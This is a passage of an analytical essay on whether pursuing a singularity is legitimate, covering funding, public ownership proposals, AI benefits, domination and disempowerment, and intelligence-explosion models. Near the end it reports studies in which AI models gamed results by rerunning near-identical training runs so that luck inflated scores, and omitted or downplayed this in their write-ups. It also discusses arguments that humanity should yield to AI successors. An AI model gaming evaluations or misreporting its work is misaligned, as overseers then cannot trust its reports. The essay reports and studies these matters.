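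The reply also includes the benefits that spill over to others but omits the risks that do. Suppose the system earning $100 billion could instead cause a catastrophe that costs the world $500 trillion, roughly the value of all household wealth, while the company's owners lose only their $1 trillion company. The owners come out ahead on average if the chance of catastrophe is below about 9%, but society does only if it is below about 0.9%, even counting the full $4.5 trillion benefit. If the chance is between those two figures, the company would go ahead when it shouldn't. These numbers are invented, and they put no value on the lives lost, but they show that spillover benefits can be 45 times a company's profit and still not justify the risk it is willing to take.

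Nordhaus's average may not fit AI. According to NBER, the share of an innovation's value that innovators capture varies widely, from almost nothing in weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public, to a large fraction in pharmaceuticals, where patents are strong. Profits shrink mainly because competitors catch up. In an intelligence explosion, the leader might pull further ahead each month, and competition would then stop spreading the gains as it did with past inventions.

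A narrower argument for public funding still holds. Companies have little reason to work on cures for diseases that mainly affect the very poor, or to publish results they could sell. Governments could pay to use AI for such cures and to publish the results, without paying to speed up the development of the most capable systems.

### Apollo, the genome and smallpox

Governments have paid for ambitious projects before, some with uncertain benefits. The pursuit of superintelligence differs from three of the best known of these projects mainly in who authorized it and who bears the risk.

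| Project | Aim | Cost | Who authorized it | Who bore the main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Land people on the moon by 1970 and bring them home | About $25 billion at the time | The US president and Congress | The astronauts |
| Human Genome Project | Read the sequence of human DNA | About $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | Congress and the governments of partner countries | People whose genes might cost them insurance or a job |
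| Smallpox eradication | End transmission everywhere | About $300 million from 1967 to 1979 | Member states of the World Health Organization | People who received the vaccine |
| Superintelligence | Build AI far above human ability | No fixed budget | Company executives, boards and investors | Everyone |

The public projects were motivated partly by rivalry. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that, two days after the Soviet Union put the first person in space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked aides how to win the space race. Vice President Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system in a report, and Kennedy announced both to Congress in May. But Congress had to approve the funding every year, and NASA canceled the last three planned landings as its budget shrank. A desire to beat a rival doesn't make a project illegitimate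 if the public can still stop it.

Apollo's dangers fell mainly on volunteers. Three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in 1967. The public faced a remote risk that returning crews would bring back lunar microbes, so NASA quarantined the first crews for three weeks. The quarantine was imperfect, but a public agency had accepted a duty to protect people who had no part in the program.

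Smallpox eradication is the best case for a grand public goal. The disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. But the vaccine also killed roughly one in every million first-time recipients, and in parts of India and Bangladesh vaccinators used force on people who refused. In 1978, after the last natural case, the virus killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. These were serious wrongs and losses, but the people who bore the risks mostly belonged to the populations the disease was killing, and health workers had known for more than a century what the vaccine could do.

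The genome project is the closest parallel in one respect, because it also had a private rival. Celera, founded in 1998, set out to finish first and sell access to its data, while the public laboratories aimed to post their sequences online within a day. The economist Heidi Williams compared the two sets of genes in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) and found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. Private competition already made the work fast, and the most valuable thing public money bought was openness. The same argument supports publishing a cure developed with AI, but it applies less well to a dangerous AI system, which could act on its own in a way a DNA sequence can't.

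### Making the pursuit public

Several proposals would give the public a formal role in building AGI. In November 2024, for example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government try to reach AGI first through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

Government ownership would only partly answer the complaint that companies are deciding alone. Bostrom points out that an American project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere, and that even Americans might have little say. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. Without the public's knowledge, the project's physicists also calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not.

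An international project could include more people. Forethought offers the model of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 and divided the votes by each country's use of international telephone lines. Under the first agreement, the United States began with about 60% and could not fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, which the United States couldn't reach without some European support, because Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%. A second agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40%. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

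The history shows that a country with a clear technical lead will sometimes share control when it wants something in return. The United States wanted goodwill during the Cold War and needed ground stations on foreign soil. The philosopher William MacAskill adapts the model to AGI in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026). He thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A monopoly could also slow down more easily than competing companies can.

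Weighting votes by use made sense for satellites because a country that stayed out risked little more than expensive telephone calls. It suits superintelligence less well because a country with few computers would have few votes, even though its people would be in as much danger as anyone else.

Bostrom proposes a third model, "open global investment," in which one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and people and governments around the world buy their shares. Governments would promise not to seize the companies or impose punitive taxes on them, though the host country could still block unsafe products or halt development. Bostrom mainly argues that the model is practical, because the law of property and shareholding already exists and a new international body could take years to set up.

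Worldwide share ownership may also be less unequal than a national project. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, Bostrom estimates about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. Worldwide share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Both figures are extremely high, and a farmer with no savings gets no vote under either plan. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but he asks what realistic alternative would give them more and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

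The voting rules could matter more than the number of shareholders. In an example Bostrom offers only as an illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares can carry 1,000. If founders held 1% of all shares, with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes and could outvote millions of other shareholders.

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a more direct form of public ownership, introducing a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies and put it in a public fund. According to AP, Sanders expects the fund to be worth nearly $7 trillion and to pay every American more than $1,000 a year. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big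 Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* quotes his justification, that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity." That would seem to give all of humanity a claim, though the payments would go only to Americans.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes a milder offer from OpenAI, which has proposed a public wealth fund and reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. Kalash thinks a limited stake without control could help AI companies regain public trust. Such a stake would give citizens some of the profits but no new power to refuse the risks.

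In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes any government ownership or control of AI, arguing that every major technological revolution brings the same calls for central management. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't settle the matter. AI might kill people who never use it, and few people would want private companies to own nuclear weapons, which carry a similar risk.

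However, a government that owned shares in AI companies and paid its citizens from the profits would lose money, and probably votes, whenever it told the companies to slow down. Bostrom sees an advantage in wide shareholding because it would give powerful people a personal reason to protect the companies from seizure, but those people would have the same reason to oppose a halt. Sanders tries to avoid this problem by giving the public voting power as well as dividends, and he also wants a moratorium on new data centers, but his commission would still have to choose between public safety and larger dividends.

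## What would a singularity be good for, and what could be lost even if it went well?

Even if engineers solve the alignment problem and superintelligent machines do what their makers intend, a singularity would still have to pass the first test of legitimacy, that the goal is worth achieving. Advocates expect a singularity to end most disease, greatly lengthen lives, create abundance and speed up science. Critics doubt that intelligence can deliver all of this, and some think people would lose their freedom or purpose in exchange.

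### The promised benefits

Amodei made the most detailed case for the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about the first five to ten years after the arrival of powerful AI, which he compares to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." He defines it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

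| Area | What Amodei thinks AI could achieve | How sure he is |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, ending nearly all infectious disease and most cancer, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 | Fairly confident about the pace, less so about the details |
| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness, and a better everyday experience for everyone | Much the same, with doubts about conditions rooted in the brain's structure |
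| Poverty | Growth of 20% a year in developing countries | Hopeful, but he calls this a dream scenario |
| Peace and democracy | Fairer courts, better public services and stronger democracies | Not confident, since AI can help both sides in any conflict |
| Work and meaning | Enough wealth to support people who have no jobs | He has no clear answer about how to organize such an economy |

Some of the figures are less certain than they seem. Amodei supports the doubled lifespan partly by noting that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century, but much of that rise came from fewer children dying. If a third of babies die at birth and everyone else lives to 60, life expectancy is 40. Saving all the babies raises it to 60 without anyone living longer than 60. Amodei acknowledges this difference between life expectancy and lifespan, and adds that some drugs lengthen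 rats' maximum lifespan by 25% to 50% and that some turtles live 200 years. These facts suggest that biology sets no universal limit near 100, but they don't suggest that a treatment for people is close.

His figures for cancer aren't quite consistent either. He observes that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible. At 2% a year, deaths would fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred, so to reach 95%, AI would have to make more than a century of ordinary progress in a decade. Still, the benefits could be much smaller than promised and remain worth having. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, and a treatment that saved only half of them would be among the greatest achievements in the history of medicine.

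### Is intelligence what holds these things back?

All of these predictions depend on how much more people could achieve if they, or their machines, were smarter. Amodei thinks extra intelligence helps only until something else becomes the limit, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. The five limits he lists are the speed of the physical world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, people's unwillingness to change, and the laws of physics.

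He thinks more intelligence would speed up biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and the same few researchers often make several of them. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. This is decent evidence that good ideas are going unnoticed, but it relies on hindsight, because nobody counts the equally clever ideas that would have failed in the laboratory.

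*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a draft from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, argues that intelligence is not a single scale on which more is always better. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit their lives, and an extra ability can be a burden if it brings in more information than the animal can sort through or uses more energy. Anyone who expects superintelligence to solve a problem should therefore say which abilities the problem requires.

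According to the draft, a machine that surpassed people in every possible dimension of intelligence might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations might take so long that its answer to climate change would come too late. A more limited machine could arrive sooner but might lack the abilities needed to solve the problem. Advocates seldom explain how either machine would end poverty or stop global warming. These problems persist partly because solving them would require many people and governments to act against their short-term interests, and a solution must be morally acceptable as well as effective.

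The draft's doubts about machines have held up poorly. It saw no good reason to assume that fluency in language would lead to scientific creativity, and questioned whether current methods could produce even human-level AI. AI agents built on language models have since solved several famous open problems in mathematics, including Navier–Stokes, which is creative work by any ordinary standard. This doesn't show that the same systems could persuade a parliament to pass a carbon tax, so the point about different dimensions of intelligence still holds in a weaker form.

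Its doubts about the world have held up better. Mathematics is unusual because it requires almost nothing but thinking. A proof needs no patients, factories or permits, and a computer can check it. The breakthroughs of 2026 show how well machines can now think, but they reveal little about fields where something other than thinking limits progress.

### A drug that has to wait

The development of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows what thinking can and can't speed up. The disease scars the lungs and affects about 5 million people. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), the company's AI software chose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* describes an earlier trial in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients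 on the most effective dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 milliliters less.

A trial that small and short can't show that a drug is safe and effective, so the company began a larger one in September. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enroll 320 patients at 47 centers in China and treat each for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start, if things go well. Median survival with the disease is also three to four years, so even if the drug works, about half of the people diagnosed when the trial began may die before it is approved.

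A smarter machine might have found a better molecule, but it would still have needed a year to measure a year of lung decline. Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, and that regulators approved the first COVID vaccines after about nine months because the benefit was so clear. He is partly right, but those trials also finished quickly because so many people were catching the virus. A drug against aging, which healthy people might take for decades, could have harms that take years to appear.

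Amodei's better reply is that even if the wait for each drug is fixed, more drugs can be tested at once. If a trial takes four years, a hundred trials running side by side also take four years. This makes his compressed century of medicine much more plausible, at least for common diseases. A hundred trials the size of rentosertib's would need 32,000 volunteers, fewer than 1% of the people with pulmonary fibrosis. But if only 5,000 people in the world have a disease, there aren't enough patients for even sixteen such trials.

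After approval, a treatment still has to reach people. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case of smallpox came 181 years later. Millions of children still die each year of diseases that doctors know how to prevent or treat. Amodei points out that better inventions can make distribution easier. For example, a malaria vaccine that works after one dose would spare health workers from having to find the same child repeatedly. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, but he expects corruption, weak institutions and distrust to make this harder.

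The same is true of climate change, where AI could make clean energy so cheap that fewer governments would object to it. The Stellenbosch draft considers the riskier proposal of using more energy on AI now in the hope that superintelligence will later repair the damage. It rightly objects that this accepts a known harm in return for a remedy nobody can describe. But it goes too far in suggesting that the attempt could itself lead to human extinction, since it gives no estimate of that risk.

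Amodei makes a good case for very capable AI, but his argument gives little support to a singularity. He rejects the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, and expects AI's improvement of AI to matter less than people imagine because other factors would soon limit progress. If the speed of laboratory and clinical work is the main limit once machines are as good as the best human scientists, a mind a thousand times smarter would bring the cures only slightly sooner. It might get around that limit, for instance by simulating patients well enough to replace some trials, but nobody yet knows whether that is possible.

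### Living at another's mercy

Even if a singularity brought all of these benefits, people might live under a power they could not resist. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Most researchers who worry about this prospect try to make sure that the AI would be kind, but Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that kindness would not be enough.

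Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, relies on the republican theory of freedom. Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, holds that one person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if that capacity is never used. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful person need not take account of the other's interests and opinions. In early nineteenth-century England, a wife with an indulgent husband might spend whatever she liked, but on Pettit's view she was not free, because the law gave him control of her money and he could stop her at any time.

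People would be in the same position under a friendly superintelligence. Sparrow considers three ways a defender might try to avoid this conclusion.

Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only when the people under it can contest its decisions. A defender could say that a friendly machine would interfere only for people's own good, but Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator would do the same.

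The machine could instead act as a civil servant, asking people what they want and then doing it. But unlike a government, a superintelligence that stopped listening to citizens could not ultimately be overthrown.

Engineers might also guarantee that the machine would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow finds this case harder. He still thinks people would be unfree, because the machine could harm them if it wanted to, but he admits that this stretches ordinary ideas of freedom. Making the machine unable to want to harm people might solve this, but he doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way. A machine whose wants were permanently fixed would also be dangerous if it had misunderstood what was good for people.

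Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence and to try to please it as dogs and cats try to please their owners.

Sparrow's argument depends on the assumption that nobody could restrain the machine. If its makers could always correct it or switch it off, the machine would not be anyone's master, but its makers might become other people's masters. A singularity can avoid this objection only if people control the machines and the public controls those people.

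How much this matters depends partly on what freedom is. Many liberals think people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them, and on that view people would lose little under a perfectly kind ruler. A parent whose child is dying might accept a master in return for a cure, and Sparrow allows that some benefits could be great enough to justify the exchange. But he is right that people would be giving up freedom for these benefits, and lists of AI's benefits almost never mention that loss.

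### How people could lose influence without a takeover

People might also lose control without any machine seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Workers can strike, shoppers can go elsewhere, and a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated.

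If AI did nearly all the work, this pressure would weaken. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to faster rivals. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and the companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Each AI system might do exactly what its owner wanted while people as a whole lost their say, so alignment in the usual sense would not prevent this.

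The loss could be hard to notice because people might be getting richer. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the share that serves human wants falls from 100% to 5%. People would be five times as rich, but 95% of the economy would serve something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, so people struggle to meet their basic needs even as the economy grows.

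Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the resistance that would slow it down, such as protest, political movements and dislike of the technology. He expects the mere approach of a singularity to provoke upheaval, which he calls a social singularity. This is a fair objection to any account in which billions of people become irrelevant without resisting.

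But resistance may get harder with time. A general strike works because the country needs the strikers, and it would lose most of its force once machines could do their jobs. Jedlička's objection is therefore a better reason to expect an early struggle than to expect people to win a later one. A serious social conflict would also count against pursuing a singularity, even if people kept their influence in the end.

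### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do with their lives if everything went right. Hammerton (2024), in a review, explains the book's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do all paid work, and people need a culture of leisure that teaches them to enjoy art, sports, nature and conversation. Under deep redundancy, even the effort people make for their own benefit is unnecessary. Nobody needs to exercise if tiny robots can condition the body overnight, or to study if a machine can add knowledge directly to the brain.

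Bostrom first replies that life could be so rich in beauty and joy that some loss of purpose would be acceptable. For people who want more than pleasure, he offers purposes that don't depend on being useful. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, arranges these by how strict a person's standards are. Someone who wants only to avoid empty pleasure could study great art. Someone who wants a challenge could climb Everest on foot, as people do now even though they could hire a helicopter. Someone who needs to make a difference to others could play for a team that a whole town supports. The strictest could turn to religious ritual or to honoring a grandmother's last wish, which no machine can do for them.

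Alexander doubts that all of these would survive. If a computer could predict from a person's genes and training exactly how much he would lift, a weightlifting contest would hold no surprises. He is more attracted to an idea Bostrom mentions in passing: zones where the machines would not help and a climber who fell could die.

Some philosophers think a meaningful life has to produce something good, which deep redundancy would rule out. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but incomplete, because Bostrom never shows how to weigh a gain in joy against a loss of meaning.

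Loss of purpose is a weaker objection than loss of freedom. Amodei remarks that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem much bothered by it. Retired people garden, play cards and look after grandchildren without concluding that life is pointless. Few people would oppose a cure for cancer because it would leave oncologists feeling unneeded. People who disliked a life of leisure could also set up communities without the machines, if whoever controlled the machines allowed it.

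### Why wealth and survival may not be enough

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that humanity could survive and grow rich but still miss most of what it might have achieved. He separates the chance of avoiding catastrophe from the value of the future if people do avoid it, measured against the best future they could realistically reach. For illustration, he puts the chance of survival at 80% and the value of the future after survival at 10% of the best. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then raise the future's expected value from 8% to 10% of the best, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising the value of the future after survival to 100%, with the risk unchanged, would raise the expected value from 8% to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

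To explain why a rich and peaceful world might score as low as 10%, MacAskill and his coauthor Fin Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live as they like, at peace and in a healthy natural world. They look for a single mistake that could spoil this world without its inhabitants noticing. Its people might own vast numbers of digital minds that can suffer, or they might give those minds the vote and soon lose control of society to them. They might fill the world with blissful beings who never learn or love anything, when knowledge and friendship also matter. If the value of a future is the product of five such factors, a society that gets each one 80% right reaches only about a third of the best possible value.

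There is some historical reason to think a society can commit a great wrong without noticing it. Slave-owning societies often saw nothing wrong with slavery. The wealth of the past century also brought factory farming, in which tens of billions of animals a year live in misery, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this suffering may cancel most or all of the gain in human well-being. Someone who gives less weight to animals will reject that calculation but can still accept that people got richer while overlooking a great wrong.

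The 10% figure is much less secure than these examples. It depends on comparing a good world with the best imaginable one, which might fill galaxies, and on assuming that a future's value can keep growing with its size. A person who mainly wants her grandchildren to live well has no reason to call a common-sense utopia a failure. MacAskill admits that he doesn't know how easily anyone could improve the distant future.

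William MacAskill's practical advice matters more than his percentages for deciding whether to pursue a singularity. He thinks humanity shouldn't commit to a particular ideal yet, because people today know too little about what the best future would be. He would rather reach what he calls "viatopia," a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions thoughtfully. One of his suggestions for keeping options open is to slow the intelligence explosion. By this standard, a singularity that delivered the cures Amodei describes but let its first owners decide everything else might lose more than it gained.

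### Minds that might replace people

Some thinkers would accept a future without people if better minds took their place. The best known is the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In his 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and urges people to embrace it with courage and pride. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said at an earlier event that people should not resist the rise of AI and that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

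*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures. The argument doesn't depend on replacement being inevitable. It reasons that people have a strong moral reason to make the world much better for future generations if they can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice, and that they may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever minds they choose, including minds capable of much better lives than human ones.

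The view deserves a serious answer, because it is hard to explain why a joyful and generous mind should count for less if it runs on silicon. But nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine has experiences. If the successors felt nothing, humanity would have given up its future for a world in which nobody was better off. Even if they did feel, many people would regard the end of their families, languages and cultures as a serious loss. The succession could still be bad even if it is inevitable, as Sutton argues.

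Replacing humanity is especially hard to propose as a goal for human society because it would benefit beings who don't exist yet at the expense of everyone's descendants. A philosopher may conclude that the universe would be better off, but a government could hardly ask its citizens to fund human extinction with their taxes.

People could create new minds and continue to live alongside them, as parents live alongside their children. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making such beings could give human lives more meaning, partly because something like humanity would continue after the people now living had died. His reasons do not depend on the new minds replacing people.

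## Is the goal achievable, and does deliberate effort make a difference?

The benefits of a singularity can justify pursuing it only if the pursuit makes a difference. It would make none if a singularity were impossible, like a perpetual-motion machine, or bound to happen in the same way whatever anyone did, like the next eclipse. Yudkowsky recognized the second problem in 2000, when he rejected the idea of destiny in his principles. Supporters therefore have to show that a singularity is possible and that their efforts could change whether it happens, when it happens or how well it goes.

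### How AI could speed up its own progress

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of how such an explosion might start. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research and development (R&D). They also include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who have warned about its dangers.

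In their account, AI systems first take over most of the work of improving AI. This gives a company a much larger research staff, since it can run as many copies of a system as its chips allow. OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. That figure could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems. Even 2 million would be far more than the few thousand researchers leading companies employ.

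The automated researchers then improve the software, so the same chips can run more of them, or better ones. This can accelerate progress, but improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, and suppose that doubling *A* doubles the automated workforce. The larger workforce speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, where λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. But the next improvement is harder to find by a factor of 2^β, where β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas run out. The growth rate of *A* is therefore proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if λ is smaller, each takes longer. Researchers usually combine the two into a ratio, *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, and progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

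Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which they averaged from Ho and Whitfill's study of three areas of AI research. With these values, doubling *A* makes research 2.6 times as fast and the next improvement twice as hard to find, so the growth rate rises by 31%. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. The table starts from that pace and also shows the results if λ and β were equal or swapped.

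| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = β | λ = 1.01, β = 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (*r*) | 1.39 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Length of each doubling | 24% shorter than the last | Always the same | 31% longer than the last |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | 16 days | 4.5 months | 3.3 years |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 3.4 years | 12.5 years |

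Nine doublings make the software about 500 times better in each case. By then, progress in the first case is more than ten times as fast as today, while in the last it continues at less than a tenth of today's pace.

The best estimates of *r* are above 1 but uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the three areas the 90% range extends below 1, to about 0.7 and 0.4. Their data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains they attribute to researchers may have come from bigger computers.

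The λ of 1.40 may be a sign of this. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed at 1.39, a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. If *r* were below 1, that acceleration would never happen. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training.

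### Does growth have to become infinite?

In the table's first column, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, which would be a singularity in the mathematical sense. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, AI improves in rounds, and each round takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. If every round takes at least a day, at most 365 fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability can't become infinite in that year.

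Infinite growth would require the generation time, or the length of each round, to shrink toward zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. If the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so growth never becomes infinite. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could make rounds arbitrarily short.

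This is a good argument against a mathematical singularity, but a technological singularity doesn't require infinite growth. Ord's own models allow growth much faster than exponential even when every round takes the same time.

Training time could still slow an intelligence explosion well before physical limits did. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but by the ninth doubling in the example, the software would have to double in quality every 16 days. A company could keep up that pace only if each training run improved the software about fiftyfold, if training became much faster, or if the company could keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch.

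### Experiments, data and the work that remains

Automated researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so adding more of them without more computing power would eventually speed up research very little. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so experiments may have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data that Chan and colleagues cite suggest that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient software wouldn't remove this limit, because it would let the training runs grow as much as the experiments. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and they may get better at it. Nobody outside the AI companies has enough data to tell whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs.

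Training data may also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can get around this by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that pass a check. This method partly works in AI research, where an agent can change a training program and measure the result. It is much less applicable in biology, where the answers have to come from a laboratory or clinic.

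Even a small amount of work that AI can't do could limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI does 90% of a project a thousand times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the project goes only about ten times faster. An explosion would then depend on how quickly AI took over the remaining work. Chan and colleagues conclude that automation has not yet sped up research enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that point.

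### What happens when AI agents do the research

AI agents do best at research when they can use a score to measure their success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of misbehavior in small AI models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing methods, training the model for about 30 minutes per attempt, and comparing scores. The best method for each problem also improved the model's results on a test the agents had not seen.

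For seven of the ten problems, the experimenters also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

The comparison favored the agents because people submitted an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the people 20%, but the human figure is an average of six proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best of the six human proposals. The agents were also not very original. For example, 98% of their methods for making a model less sycophantic used the same published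 technique. Still, a company that can get good methods this cheaply has automated a useful part of alignment research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without giving them a score to work toward. The agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, and computing power for experiments. The people who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. One received 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

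The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But they gave up on these ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Other AI systems reviewed the work and identified many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

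Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. But the failure probably wasn't specific to one system, because GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when the experimenters gave it one of the questions.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two AI models an open-ended problem with a measurable result. Each had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. In the paper's human-designed method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% ignoring how much its method slowed training, and it seems to have copied older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

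Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look better. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human paper during training, still failed to solve the task fully, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. Misleading reports also weaken the feedback loop directly, because people have to check the work, which is one of the slow human tasks that could limit the pace of everything else.

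These experiments suggest that AI can already automate much of the research whose results can be scored reliably, but that it still lacks judgment about which ideas deserve more work. Nobody knows how much this weakness will slow AI development, since a large part of that development may consist of raising scores.

The weakness may not last. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, of the longest tasks that AI can complete about half the time. The time a skilled person would need for these tasks grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the share of R&D work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They project from the recent trend that AI could carry out research projects lasting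 months by mid-2028, which assumes that the trend for well-defined tasks also holds for projects that require judgment.

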